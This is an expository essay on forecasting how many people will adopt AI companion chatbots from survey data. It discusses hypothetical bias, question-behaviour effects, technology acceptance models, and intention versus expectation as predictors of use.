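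Asking about intentions may change behavior because the question brings people's existing attitudes to mind. In a study of candy bars that Spangenberg and colleagues describe, people who were asked about their intentions more often chose bars they liked and less often chose bars they disliked. Since most Americans dislike the idea of an AI partner, a survey about one might discourage more people than it encouraged. A second explanation is that people predict they will behave respectably, then feel uncomfortable if they don't live up to the prediction. That would also discourage use if people find it embarrassing to confide in a chatbot. But asking students about vices such as skipping class and drinking made them do more of these things, so asking about a companion that people find tempting but slightly shameful could either increase or reduce its use.

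A third explanation is that answering a question once makes the same response easier later. In an experiment with ice cream, asking about one new brand affected people's choices, but asking about ice cream in general did not. This suggests that asking about Replika might have more effect than asking about AI companions in general. However, Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein found in 1993 that general questions about buying a car or a computer increased purchases of each.

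The fourth explanation is that stating an intention strengthens people's commitment to it. Consistent with this, some experiments have found that questions about intentions change behaviour more than questions about attitudes do. Most polls about AI companions ask about openness or feelings, so they probably affect respondents less than an intention survey would. But they can't show what share of people follow through on their intentions, and the surveys that could are the most likely to change what people do.

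The effect can also last a long time. Alexander describes a 2002 study by Dholakia and Morwitz in which asking people about their attitudes towards banks affected their behaviour as customers for a year, with the largest effect several months after the survey. A pilot study that asked people about AI companions and followed up six months later might therefore measure their behaviour when the first survey's influence was near its peak.

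Panel data can still be useful even if asking people about their intentions changes what they buy. Armstrong and colleagues checked their wireless results against subscription data from a separate sample of households and from the market as a whole. Intention-based forecasts were still more accurate than extrapolation, so the effect of being asked can't fully explain their success.

A pilot study could directly measure how asking people about their intentions affects total uptake of AI companions. Researchers would randomly divide people into two groups, ask only one group about its intentions, and ask both groups six months later whether they had used a companion. If uptake were about 10%, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points with 1,000 people in each group, and about 1.2 points with 5,000.

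Uptake in the group that wasn't asked about its intentions wouldn't show what share of people who intended to adopt did so, because nobody would know who they were. But someone who only wants to forecast total uptake could adjust the forecast to match uptake in that group.

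## Hypothetical bias in what people say they would pay

Since the 1970s, economists have tested survey answers against real choices, mostly by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they do pay. The difference is called hypothetical bias. No single correction factor fits the evidence, although it is widely believed that people overstate by a factor of two or three. Even the right factor would apply to amounts of money rather than numbers of users, so a forecaster can't simply divide the share of people who say they would use an AI companion by it.

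### How researchers measure the bias

Most of this evidence comes from research on contingent valuation, a survey method for estimating what people would pay for goods that nobody sells. Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, gives the example of wolves in Yellowstone National Park. Before the wolves returned, economists could not infer from people's behaviour what they would pay just to know that wolves lived there. In such cases, economists describe a programme and ask people whether they would vote for it at a given cost to their household. They vary the cost between respondents, so they can see how support falls as the cost rises.

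Large sums can depend on these surveys. Crane (2018) recounts in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* that lawyers had to put a price on protecting Alaska's animals and natural resources after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Carson and colleagues note that industry groups have lobbied against contingent valuation, the method of using surveys to ask people what they would pay.

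To measure hypothetical bias, researchers usually divide people into two groups and give only one group a real choice. Suppose a hundred people say they would pay $18 on average for an electric juicer, while another hundred bid $12 on average in an auction whose winner has to buy it. The ratio of stated to actual value is 1.5, so people overstate what they would pay by 50%. Many experimenters use an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. People have no reason to bid dishonestly in such an auction, because bidding less than the juicer is worth to them can't lower the price they pay and might lose them a bargain.

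Even real payments are an imperfect benchmark. Loomis points out that bidders may refuse to bid above the shop price, even if the product is worth more to them. If researchers ask for donations to a public good, such as cleaner water, people may give little and hope that others will pay. Both problems make the bias look larger than it is. But Wuyang Hu, an economist quoted by Crane, thinks the measured bias may be too small, because "real" spending in an experiment only imitates real life and participants may know that researchers are watching.

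### What the meta-analyses found

Several meta-analyses have combined the results of these comparisons. List and Gallet (2001) concluded that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about 3. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a median ratio of only 1.35. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, compiled the largest collection of studies. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, updated the earlier work with a model that allows for similarities between results from the same study. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, looked only at private goods and services, which people buy for their own use.

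| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Ratio of stated to actual value |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies | about 3 on average |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 ratios | mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 studies | about 2 on average |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 studies, 462 ratios | mean 2.11, median 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, 115 ratios | 1.21, averaging logarithms |

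Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of average. For example, five invented studies with ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 10 have a median of 1.4 and a mean of 3.0. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1.9, because the extreme study counts for less.

The real data are skewed in the same way. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the ten largest ratios average 10.3 and the other 73 average 1.54, so 12% of the ratios account for nearly half of their sum. A ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, and it gets very large when people actually pay almost nothing. In one study, people said they would pay $109 for something and paid $12. Schmidt and Bijmolt excluded that result and another with a ratio of about eight, which is one reason their average is so low.

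List and Gallet's factor of 3 also depends on a few extreme results. In an earlier working paper, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003) found that two of the ratios, 28.2 and 25.8, came from a single study by Brookshire and Coursey. That study measured how much money people would accept to go without something, rather than how much they would pay to get it. It also used an open question for the hypothetical amounts and an auction for the real ones, so the ratios may partly reflect this difference in method. If the factor of 3 is a simple mean of List and Gallet's 58 observations, leaving out these two would lower it to about 2.1.

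The median is a better guide to a typical survey, but a forecaster can't ignore the high ratios. Murphy and colleagues found no pattern that would identify them in advance and thought it premature to dismiss them as outliers. One in ten of Atozou and colleagues' ratios for private goods was above about 3.7. People sometimes understate what they would pay, as they did in 16 of Schmidt and Bijmolt's 115 results. Loomis describes a survey in which hunters understated the value of deer and elk licences by about 50%, and suggests that people may give low answers to such questions for fear of raising the fee.

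The meta-analyses also disagree about which kinds of goods produce large ratios. According to Atozou and colleagues, three earlier meta-analyses found less bias for private goods than for public ones, one found more, and one found no clear difference. Their own analysis found no clear difference either. Murphy and colleagues found that the ratio rises with the amount stated, from a predicted 1.8 when people say they would pay $7 to 2.6 when they say $27. Part of that rise is automatic, because the stated amount is the numerator of the ratio.

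Schmidt and Bijmolt's results apply most closely to AI companions. Their model predicts that people who are asked directly what they would pay overstate it by 9% for convenience goods and 28% for specialty goods, which people put a lot of effort into choosing. It isn't obvious which of these a companion resembles. In the raw averages, people overstated by about 28% for physical products and only 7% for services, but that difference wasn't statistically clear once the researchers accounted for other features of the studies.

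They also found no extra bias for innovations, which seems to conflict with Alexander's finding that people follow through less often on plans to buy really new products. But Alexander waited about four months before asking what people had done. In a typical experiment on hypothetical bias, people make the real choice on the spot, so they have no time to forget, lose interest or find something better. Even an accurate measure of hypothetical bias would therefore leave out much of what can happen between a survey about AI companions and the date being forecast.

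### Warning people about the bias

One remedy, which economists call "cheap talk", is to tell respondents that people in surveys tend to overstate what they would pay, and to ask them to answer as if they had to pay now.

Warnings help somewhat on average. Crane reports that they reduced the gap between stated and real spending by 41% in Penn and Hu's 2018 meta-analysis. Penn and Hu's *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019) combined 67 studies and found that warnings lowered stated values by about 20%. The two figures are consistent if people state twice what they would pay. If they say $20 and would pay $10, removing 41% of the $10 gap lowers the answer by $4.10, or about 20%.

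Of the eight estimates that Loomis lists, the warning eliminated the bias in three, reduced it in three, had no effect in one and overcorrected in one. Penn and Hu found that warnings work better when the bias is larger, so some of the apparent failures may come from studies with little bias to remove.

Carson and Groves (2010), in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, object that nobody has properly explained why warning respondents against saying yes too readily should work. Respondents might take the warning as a hint that earlier buyers were disappointed, and lower their answers. Lower answers are more accurate only if the original ones were too high, though researchers tend to count any fall as an improvement. With AI companions, embarrassment may already make answers too low, in which case a warning could make the forecast worse.

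### Discounting uncertain answers

Another remedy is to ask people how certain they are. Someone who says they would pay $10 a month for an AI companion then rates their certainty from 1 to 10, and the researcher counts a "yes" as a "no" if the rating is below a cutoff. If the cutoff is 7, and 20 people in 100 say yes but only 12 of them give a rating of at least 7, the adjusted share is 12%. The idea is that many people who are unsure would back out if they had to pay.

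Adjusting answers based on follow-up certainty questions seems to work better than a "cheap talk" warning. Crane reports that it reduced the gap by 99% in Penn and Hu's 2018 data. Loomis found that it eliminated the bias in six of ten estimates, reduced it in two and overcorrected in two. *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (Penn and Hu, 2023) also concludes that it is more effective than cheap talk and can remove the bias or even overcorrect.

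The main difficulty is choosing the cutoff. Loomis reports that a cutoff of about 7 matches real donations reasonably well, but donations may be too low a benchmark, and nobody has tested which cutoff would match use of AI companions. Until someone does, researchers can report results for several cutoffs, which would at least show how much the forecast depends on the choice. In the example above, a cutoff of 6 might give 15% and a cutoff of 8 might give 8%.

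Certainty adjustments can overcorrect. In Atozou and colleagues' model, they cut the ratio of stated to actual value by about 47% on average. Among results without a remedy, the mean ratio was 2.52 and the median 1.58. A 47% cut would lower 2.52 to about 1.3, which is still too high, but 1.58 to about 0.8, which is too low.

The usual adjustment also changes only yes answers, recoding the uncertain ones as no. Because it never counts an uncertain no as a possible user, it misses people who say they won't subscribe but later do, as does the simple weighting rule for purchase scales. Asking everyone for a probability, as Juster did, avoids this problem.

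### Making the answers matter

Carson and Groves think the important distinction is between questions with and without consequences. A question is consequential if respondents believe their answers might influence a decision they care about. They then have a reason to think about the result, much as voters do. If their answers can't affect anything, economic theory makes no prediction about what they will say.

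Giving answers consequences doesn't guarantee that people will answer honestly. The safest design is a single yes-or-no question about a public programme, with a cost that everyone must pay if it goes ahead, because no one gains by answering dishonestly. If the cost is $50, someone who values the programme at $60 gains $10 if it passes, so they should say yes, while someone who values it at $40 loses $10, so they should say no.

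Surveys of this kind have come close to the results of real votes. In a survey described by Carson and Groves, 48% favoured a Rhode Island water supply project at a cost of $250, and 46% voted for it in the binding referendum that followed. In a Massachusetts survey described by Loomis, 50.7% supported a property tax for open space and historic preservation, and 53.5% voted for it. Both cases compare shares of people, which is the comparison a forecaster of uptake needs.

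A consumer product doesn't meet these conditions, because nobody has to buy it. People who are mildly curious about a new product have an incentive to say they would buy it, since that might encourage a company to launch it and they can still decide later. For a product already on sale, people have an incentive to seem more price-sensitive than they are, in the hope of a lower price. Carson and Groves argue that these incentives explain why surveys tend to overpredict purchases of new products, while respondents seem more price-sensitive about existing products than real shoppers are.

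Critics of contingent valuation doubt that better questions can fix it. Cummings and Harrison argued in 1993 that no theory connected answers about hypothetical payments with real behaviour, and that no compelling body of evidence showed that the two matched. The economist Jerry Hausman titled his 2012 article on the method "From Dubious to Hopeless".

Carson and Groves reply that their theory fills the first gap, and that "hypothetical bias" is itself poorly defined. When a charity asks for donations, for example, people may exaggerate in a survey to help get the project started and then give less than it is worth to them, hoping others will pay. The project's value to them lies somewhere between the two amounts, so the difference between the amounts doesn't measure the survey's error. Carson and Groves also cite a large meta-analysis in which contingent valuation gave slightly lower values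 on average than methods based on behaviour, such as house purchases. Murphy and colleagues point out that those methods also have large errors, so agreement between them and surveys doesn't prove that either is right.

The defence is fairly convincing for surveys that resemble a referendum, but weak for polls about AI companions. Carson and Groves dismiss most experiments on hypothetical bias because answers to the hypothetical questions had no consequences. The same is true of most questions about companions. Someone who tells YouGov that they could never fall in love with a chatbot has little reason to think anything depends on the answer. The experiments that Carson and Groves consider irrelevant to policy surveys may therefore be quite relevant to these polls.

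### From amounts of money to numbers of users

How far a survey overestimates the number of subscribers depends on how many people would really pay less than the price but say they would pay at least that much, not just on how much people overstate. Suppose an AI companion costs $10 a month, and everyone says they would pay $12 but overstates by a factor of 1.35. They would really pay about $8.90, so the survey predicts that everyone will subscribe and nobody does. If they had all said $30, the same overstatement would make no difference, because everyone would still be willing to pay more than $22.

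To convert a ratio into a share of users, a forecaster has to assume something about how willingness to pay varies. A common choice is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the amounts follow a bell curve. If everyone overstates by the same factor, then:

share who would really pay = 1 − Φ(z + ln k / σ)

k is the factor by which people overstate, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the point on that curve with the survey's share of buyers above it. If 20% of people state more than the price, z is 0.84. With k = 3 and σ = 1, the sum in brackets is 0.84 + 1.10 = 1.94, and 2.6% of people would actually pay, compared with the 6.7% found by dividing 20% by 3.

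The next table gives the results for several factors, with σ = 1.

| People overstate by a factor of | If 50% state more than the price | If 20% do | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.21 | 42% would pay | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| 1.35 | 38% | 12.7% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 24% | 6.2% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 14% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

The same factor reduces the forecast proportionally more when fewer people say they would pay. A factor of 3 cuts 50% to 14%, a little more than a quarter of the stated share, but cuts 5% to 0.3%, about a sixteenth. AI companions are likely to be at the low end, where using a factor of 3 instead of 1.35 changes the forecast most proportionally.

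The result also depends on how much people's values differ. If 20% of people state a value above the price and everyone overstates by a factor of 3, the share who would actually pay is 8.2% when the spread σ is 2 and 0.1% when it is 0.5. When values are close together, many of the people who say yes have stated values only just above the price. A pollster could estimate the spread by asking about several prices, but most polls about companions don't mention a price.

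The assumption that everyone overstates by the same factor may be the weakest part of the calculation. If 10 people in 100 exaggerated wildly and the rest answered accurately, the average stated amount could still be three times the average real one. But if 20 of the 100 stated more than the price, at most 10 would be exaggerating, so at least 10% would really pay, compared with 2.6% under the earlier assumption. A forecaster can't tell from a ratio of averages which case applies.

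Murphy and colleagues left out 13 studies that reported only how many people said yes in the hypothetical and real choices. They argue that researchers shouldn't mix ratios of yeses with ratios of dollars, because the two mean different things. The studies that count yeses are more useful for forecasting uptake.

### A product that is free to try

Many AI companions are free to try, and ratios of stated to actual payment can't correct a forecast of uptake at a price of zero. Anyone who would pay a positive amount should be willing to use a free product, and dividing that amount by three still leaves it positive. The correction would therefore leave the forecast unchanged, however much people had overstated what they would pay.

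Free products still have drawbacks, such as lost time, lost privacy and embarrassment. People may misjudge these in a survey, as they misjudge money, but the error doesn't always make them more likely to say yes. In this invented example, two people put a monthly dollar value on a companion's benefits and drawbacks, first when they answer a survey and again when they have the chance to use one.

| | Benefit | Time | Privacy | Embarrassment | Balance |
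|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, in the survey | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | +1, says yes |
| Ana, in real life | 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 | −2, doesn't use it |
| Ben, in the survey | 10 | 3 | 2 | 6 | −1, says no |
| Ben, in real life | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 | +3, uses it |

Ana overlooks how much of her evening a companion would take up. She can say yes without giving up that time, just as a respondent in a juicer experiment can say yes without spending money, so surveys probably overstate use. Ben would rather not tell a pollster that he wants an AI companion but doesn't mind using one in private, so surveys may understate use among people like him.

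Privacy concerns could make surveys either understate or overstate uptake. People often say they care about privacy and then share their data anyway, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. If they do the same with companions, privacy worries will reduce stated interest more than actual use. But if the survey never mentions that a company may store their conversations, some people may say yes and change their minds when they find out. NERA's *Survey Response Bias and the 'Privacy Paradox'* describes an experiment on whether surveys contribute to the paradox. Researchers asked people to choose among imaginary ride-hailing services, and only one version of the survey listed location sharing as a feature. A pollster could similarly tell half of the respondents what a companion app does with their conversations, and compare their answers with those of the other half.

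To reduce the effect of embarrassment, a pollster could ask what other people would do. Loomis reports that asking people what others would pay eliminated hypothetical bias in two laboratory experiments, apparently because respondents no longer felt they had to look generous. A respondent might find it easier to say that people like him would use a companion than to say that he would. But people may know little about how others use chatbots, and their guesses could reflect what they have read in the news.

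Researchers could avoid the question of money by comparing hypothetical and real choices about a free companion. They could ask a random half of respondents whether they would talk to one for ten minutes if they had the chance that day, and give the other half a working link. If 20% of the first group said yes and 12% of the second group had the conversation, the bias would be 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points for groups of 1,000. Because both figures are shares of people, the forecaster wouldn't need to assume anything about willingness to pay. The real conversations would have to be private, since some people might avoid the link if they thought the researchers were reading what they wrote.

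## Technology acceptance models and actual use

Much of the academic research on chatbots, including AI companions, uses technology acceptance models, which explain people's intention to use a technology by their beliefs about it. These models often account for most of the variation in stated intentions. But many of the studies don't measure whether people go on to use the technology, and even a perfect explanation of intentions wouldn't be enough to forecast how many people will.

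### From beliefs to use

Fred Davis proposed the technology acceptance model in 1986 to explain why people accept or reject computer systems. Perceived usefulness is how much a person thinks a system would improve their performance, and perceived ease of use is how much they think using it would be free of effort. In the model, both beliefs affect whether people intend to use the system, and intention affects actual use. Perceived ease of use also affects perceived usefulness, since people get more out of a system that is easier to operate.

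In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues, including Davis, combined this model with several rivals into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). Researchers measure its parts by asking people how strongly they agree with statements. The examples below come from *Positive Psychological Well-Being and Determinants of Social Robot Acceptability Among Patients*, which surveyed people with heart failure on a scale from 1 to 7.

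| Construct | What it measures | Typical statement |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | Usefulness | "I would find a social robot useful in my everyday life" |
| Effort expectancy | Ease of use | "I would find the social robot easy to use" |
| Social influence | What other people want | "People who are important to me think that I should use a social robot" |
| Facilitating conditions | Resources and support | "I would have the resources necessary to use a social robot" |
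| Behavioural intention | Intention | "If it was available to me, I intend to use a social robot" |

In the original UTAUT, the first three constructs affect intention, while facilitating conditions affect use directly. Someone may intend to use a robot but be unable to get one. The heart failure survey instead models facilitating conditions as another influence on intention. Its intention statement also assumes that a robot is available and gives no date, so a patient could agree with it without planning to use one.

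### Studies that stop at intention

In *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*, Pitts and Motamedi (2026) surveyed 229 undergraduates about using chatbots for learning. They added trust, enjoyment and social norms to Davis's two beliefs, and the five together explained 70.2% of the variation in students' intentions. The study didn't observe any use. The outcome in the model was intention, measured by agreement with four statements. Students also reported how often they used chatbots (63% said daily or weekly, 31% less often and 6% never), but the researchers used these answers only to describe the sample.

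The fitted model is:

intention = 0.385 × usefulness + 0.247 × enjoyment + 0.142 × ease of use + 0.093 × social norms + 0.077 × trust

Each quantity is the number of standard deviations by which a student is above or below the sample's average. A student who finds chatbots one standard deviation more useful than average, and is average otherwise, should have an intention 0.385 standard deviations above average. (Only the coefficients for usefulness and enjoyment are clearly distinguishable from zero.)

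Everything in this equation is relative to the average, so it can't predict the average itself. If the students had all overstated or all understated their intention by half a point on the five-point scale, the coefficients and the 70.2% would be the same. That shared error is the most important thing to know when forecasting total uptake.

Beliefs also explain less of the variation in use than the 70.2% they explain in intention. If intention correlates with use at 0.53, the average that Sheppard and colleagues found, it explains 28% of the variation in use. Beliefs that affect use only through intention would then explain 0.702 × 0.28, or about 20%, of that variation.

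Other researchers define acceptance as intention. *A Study about Distribution and Acceptance of Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (2025), which covers the general population and specialists in Germany, measures acceptance with statements about, for example, wanting to try a psychological chatbot. It separately measures how often people use such chatbots.

It would be risky to treat even the share of respondents in such a survey who intend to use a technology as a forecast. In *Behavioral intention to use mental health chatbots in Saudi Arabia*, a survey of 533 people, 68.9% had a "high" intention and 43.5% had already used a chatbot for psychological support or mental health information. But only 30% agreed that a chatbot could improve their psychological well-being. The researchers counted any intention score above 5 as high. No point on an agreement scale naturally separates people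 who plan to use a chatbot from those who don't, and a stricter cut-off would have given a smaller share.

### What reviews found about use

This focus on intention is long-standing. Yousafzai, Foxall and Pallister (2007), in *Technology acceptance*, combined 569 findings from 95 studies of Davis's model and concluded that researchers had mostly studied intention and its effect on self-reported use. They questioned whether that emphasis was justified when researchers could measure actual use.

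In *Does the Technology Acceptance Model predict Actual Use?*, Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010) searched six digital libraries and found 79 studies that had measured use, either by asking people or by recording it. They counted how often each part of the model was significantly related to use. Intention was likely to be correlated with use, but usefulness and ease of use were less likely to be. These counts show how consistently a link appears but not how strong it is, and a small study can miss a real link by chance.

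Weaker results for beliefs are expected if Davis's model has the causal order right. Perceived usefulness and intention correlated at 0.80 among Pitts and Motamedi's students. If intention correlates with use at 0.53, and perceived usefulness affects use only through intention, then perceived usefulness correlates with use at 0.80 × 0.53, or 0.42. Polls that ask whether AI companions have benefits, or whether people feel comfortable with them, therefore probably predict who will use one less well than polls that ask about intentions.

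A later review, Jeyaraj's (2021) *Rethinking the Intention to Behavior Link in Information Technology Use*, analysed 113 studies, some of which found that intention influenced use and some that it did not. Differences in research design, such as who answered and which technology they used, didn't significantly explain the disagreement. But Jeyaraj found that researchers had mixed up future use with current or past use. A study that asks people in March what they intend to do and how often they used a system in February can't test whether they did what they intended.

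### Why a single questionnaire flatters intentions

Surveys that include existing users can make intentions look much more predictive than they are. Suppose 20 people in a group of 100 already use an AI companion, and all of them intend to continue. Of the other 80, 10 intend to start. In a single questionnaire, intention and current use correlate at 0.76, although the questionnaire can't show whether any of those 10 people later start.

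Suppose a survey of 100 people includes 20 who already use an AI companion and intend to continue, and 80 non-users, 10 of whom intend to start. Six months later, all 20 users are still using a companion. One of the 10 non-users who intended to start has done so, and so have 7 of the 70 who didn't intend to. Intention does not predict which non-users start, since 10% of both groups do. But across all 100 people, intention and later use correlate at 0.61, because existing users both intended to use a companion and kept using one. Forecasters interested in growth should therefore calculate the correlation and the follow-through rate for non-users alone.

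People's answering habits can also raise the correlation. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and some avoid the ends of a scale. Others try to be consistent, so after calling a chatbot useful, they say they intend to use it. Researchers call the resulting error common method bias.

Suppose that answering style accounts for a fifth of the variation in every answer, that it is unrelated to people's real intentions and use, and that the true correlation between those is 0.40. If both measures come from the same questionnaire:

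observed correlation = (1 − 0.2) × 0.40 + 0.2 = 0.52

If use comes from a company's records instead, style affects only the intention answers:

observed correlation = √(1 − 0.2) × 0.40 = 0.36

Intention would seem to explain 27% of the variation in use in the first case and 13% in the second. Answering style may therefore partly explain why, as Conner and Norman noted, intentions predict self-reported physical activity better than measured activity. Inaccurate memories could also contribute.

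### Intention or expectation

Davis also helped to develop the main alternative to intention, behavioural expectation, which is what people think they will do. In 1985 he and Paul Warshaw complained that researchers were mixing questions about what people planned to do with questions about what they expected to do.

*Predicting consumers' trial/adoption of new technology* argues that expectations predict behaviour better than intentions do because people take obstacles into account when forming expectations. It combines ten studies that measured the two separately. Expectation had the higher correlation with behaviour in all ten, averaging 0.51 compared with 0.40 for intention. Earlier reviews had found smaller differences. Sheppard and colleagues' averages were 0.57 for expectation and 0.49 for intention, and they didn't consider the difference reliable. Their difference may have been smaller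 partly because they included studies whose questions mixed the two.

Expectation's advantage over intention seems to depend on whether people foresee obstacles. For behaviour that people saw as a goal they might fail to reach, the average correlations were 0.50 for expectation and 0.38 for intention. For behaviour without foreseeable obstacles, they were 0.40 and 0.34, but only three studies measured this smaller difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

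In *Experience and Facilitating Conditions as Impediments to Consumers’ New Technology Adoption*, Mahardika, Thomas and colleagues tested the idea with a phone app that reads two-dimensional barcodes. They recruited 255 members of an American online panel who didn't know the technology and hadn't installed such an app. They asked 120 about their intention to adopt the app and the other 135 about their expectation of adopting it.

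The researchers then varied the obstacles. They let some participants create their own barcodes, while others only read about them. The system also told participants, at random, that their phone was or was not compatible with the app. Everyone then answered the same questions again and chose whether to install the app. Finally, the researchers offered those who had installed it a barcode coupon. To show that they had used the app, participants had to scan the coupon and enter the number it contained.

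Expectation correlated with use at 0.73 and intention at 0.62. A gap this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time when testing only for an advantage to expectation, and about 11% when testing for a difference in either direction. The gap was widest among people who had only read about barcodes (0.71 compared with 0.53) and almost disappeared among those who had tried making them (0.75 compared with 0.73). When people learned that their phone was incompatible, their average intention fell by 1.4 points on a nine-point scale, while their average expectation fell by 0.75.

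The experiment is better evidence than a single questionnaire, because the researchers observed what people did. But scanning one coupon for a reward is very different from using an app regularly. The comparison between intention and expectation is also imperfect, because one of the three intention statements was "I predict I will adopt" the app, which sounds more like an expectation. If so, the experiment may have understated the difference.

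In a 2006 study by Venkatesh and colleagues, more experience with a technology strengthened the link between intention and use and weakened the link between expectation and use. A longer wait between survey and use had the opposite effect. AI companions present few obvious obstacles, so expectation may predict use only slightly better than intention among people who already use chatbots. Its advantage may be larger among people who have never tried a chatbot, and in longer-range forecasts.

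As with intentions, though, a higher correlation doesn't guarantee a more accurate forecast of total uptake.

### What the models are for

Researchers who use acceptance models can reasonably reply that they aim to explain why people accept a technology, not to forecast how many will. Pitts and Motamedi, for instance, draw lessons for teachers and chatbot designers but don't predict the number of users. A designer choosing whether to improve a companion's memory or its menus doesn't need to know total uptake.

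The reply is fair up to a point, and it means that the fault lies mainly with forecasters who use the models for another purpose. But a model that explains intention also explains use only if the two have the same causes, and ease of use shows why they may not. Pitts and Motamedi found no clear direct link between ease of use and intention among the students they studied. They suggest that chatbots are so easy to talk to that effort no longer distinguishes people who want to use one from people who don't.

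Ease could still raise uptake among non-intenders while leaving intentions unchanged, and a study whose only outcome is intention can't detect that effect.

### Acceptance studies of AI companions

Three 2026 studies applied these models to AI companions. *Why should I use social chatbots?* (Rüth, Eifler and Schneider, 2026) studied "potential users", meaning people who don't yet use social chatbots regularly. *Exploring the psychological factors influencing intention to use AI virtual companions* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Factors influencing single young adults’ intentions to accept AI virtual companion apps* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people in China who had already used a companion.

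| Study | Who answered | Outcome | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rüth and colleagues | 180 people, mostly psychology students | Intention to use social chatbots | Not measured |
| Sun and colleagues | 712 people who had used an AI companion | Willingness to continue, recommend it and use it more often | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | 635 single young adults who had used one for at least a month | Intention to accept companion apps | Not measured |

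None of the three studies can provide a follow-through rate, because none followed up with the same people. The two Chinese studies also can't show how many non-users will start, because they included only users. Their outcomes cover more than use. Sun and colleagues combined willingness to continue with willingness to recommend a companion to friends or family, but someone who uses one every night might be too embarrassed to recommend it.

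Rüth and colleagues' study comes closest to what a forecaster wants. Its model explained 75% of the variation in intention, but mostly through a single scale measuring experience, with statements such as "I would describe myself as a user of social chatbots". The scale's correlation with intention was 0.84, which amounts to about 71% of the variation. The other 13 characteristics, including usefulness, trust, age, and loneliness-related measures such as social support, added only about 4 percentage points. To a large extent, the model shows that people who see themselves as users intend to use social chatbots.

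The average intention in that study was low, even though participants thought social chatbots were easy to use. A model can therefore explain most of the variation in intention even when most people don't intend to use the product, so the 75% figure doesn't indicate high demand.

Sun and colleagues' model explained only 36% of the variation in intention, perhaps partly because everyone in the sample had already chosen to try a companion. They checked for common method bias by testing whether a single factor accounted for more than half of the variation in all the answers. It accounted for 34%, and they concluded that serious bias was unlikely. This is weak reassurance, because the test could easily miss a bias as large as the one in the earlier example, where answering style accounted for only a fifth of the variation in each answer but raised a correlation from 0.40 to 0.52.

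Even the ranking of reasons for using a companion is less certain than it looks. In Sun and colleagues' main analysis, trust came first, followed by enjoyment, human-likeness and usefulness. They then trained a neural network ten times to estimate the relative importance of the same four factors, and reported that human-likeness was almost as important as trust. The four factors' shares of importance should add up to 1 in each run, and in eight runs they roughly do. In the other two they add up to 1.8 and 1.7, because human-likeness has shares of 0.902 and 0.807. These look like misprints for 0.092 and 0.087, which would bring both totals to about 1. With those values, human-likeness falls from second place to last, with about half the importance of trust.

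Liu and colleagues found that intention to use an app correlated most strongly with how well the app adapted to its user (0.41), followed by how personal it felt (0.37). A company might use these results to decide which features to test. To learn whether the features increase use, it would have to give them to a random group of users and compare how often that group and other users came back.

Following people over time is feasible. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) reports a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. A pilot study of the kind suggested earlier could also compare two questions by asking half of the non-users whether they intend to use an AI companion within a year and the other half to estimate the chance that they will.

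## Whether people can foresee their own use of an AI companion

To estimate their chance of using an AI companion within a year, people need some idea of what using one would be like. Someone who has owned several cars knows roughly when they will want another, but someone who has never confided in a chatbot has to guess how it would feel and whether they would want to do it again. A forecaster needs to know whether people who have never used a companion tend to underestimate or overestimate their future use.

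Nobody appears to have checked such guesses against later use, so the evidence is indirect.

### Opinions formed without experience

Psychologists have long thought that attitudes predict behaviour better when people base them on direct experience. *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) tested this in a meta-analysis of 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants. It included only studies in which people formed an attitude towards something new to them, such as an unfamiliar puzzle or a proposed university exam, and later had a chance to act on it. In some studies people tried the new thing themselves, and in others they only read or heard about it.

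Glasman and Albarracín found an average correlation of 0.52 between attitudes and behaviour. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, they found that attitudes predicted behaviour better when people had direct experience. They found the same when they compared conditions within the same research report. Without adjustment, the correlation was lower with direct experience (0.41) than without it (0.52). One of the differences was in the information people had. People who try something usually find both good and bad points in it, whereas many participants without experience had heard arguments for only one side. Attitudes predicted behaviour better after one-sided information (0.55, compared with 0.43).

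Experience therefore seems to help if everything else is equal, but it rarely is. Someone who has tried an AI companion may have mixed feelings about it, which may make their behavior harder to predict than that of someone who has only read warnings and may have a simple opinion that they act on consistently.

The meta-analysis is also very different from a forecast of companion use. Most of the studies were laboratory experiments with students. In 44% of the conditions, researchers measured behaviour immediately after attitudes, and the longest gap was about two weeks. The results are correlations, which are of little help in estimating total uptake.

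Attitudes towards a behaviour were better predictors of what people did than attitudes towards an object (0.58, compared with 0.44). So a pollster would probably learn more by asking how people feel about talking to a chatbot when they are lonely than by asking how they feel about AI companions.

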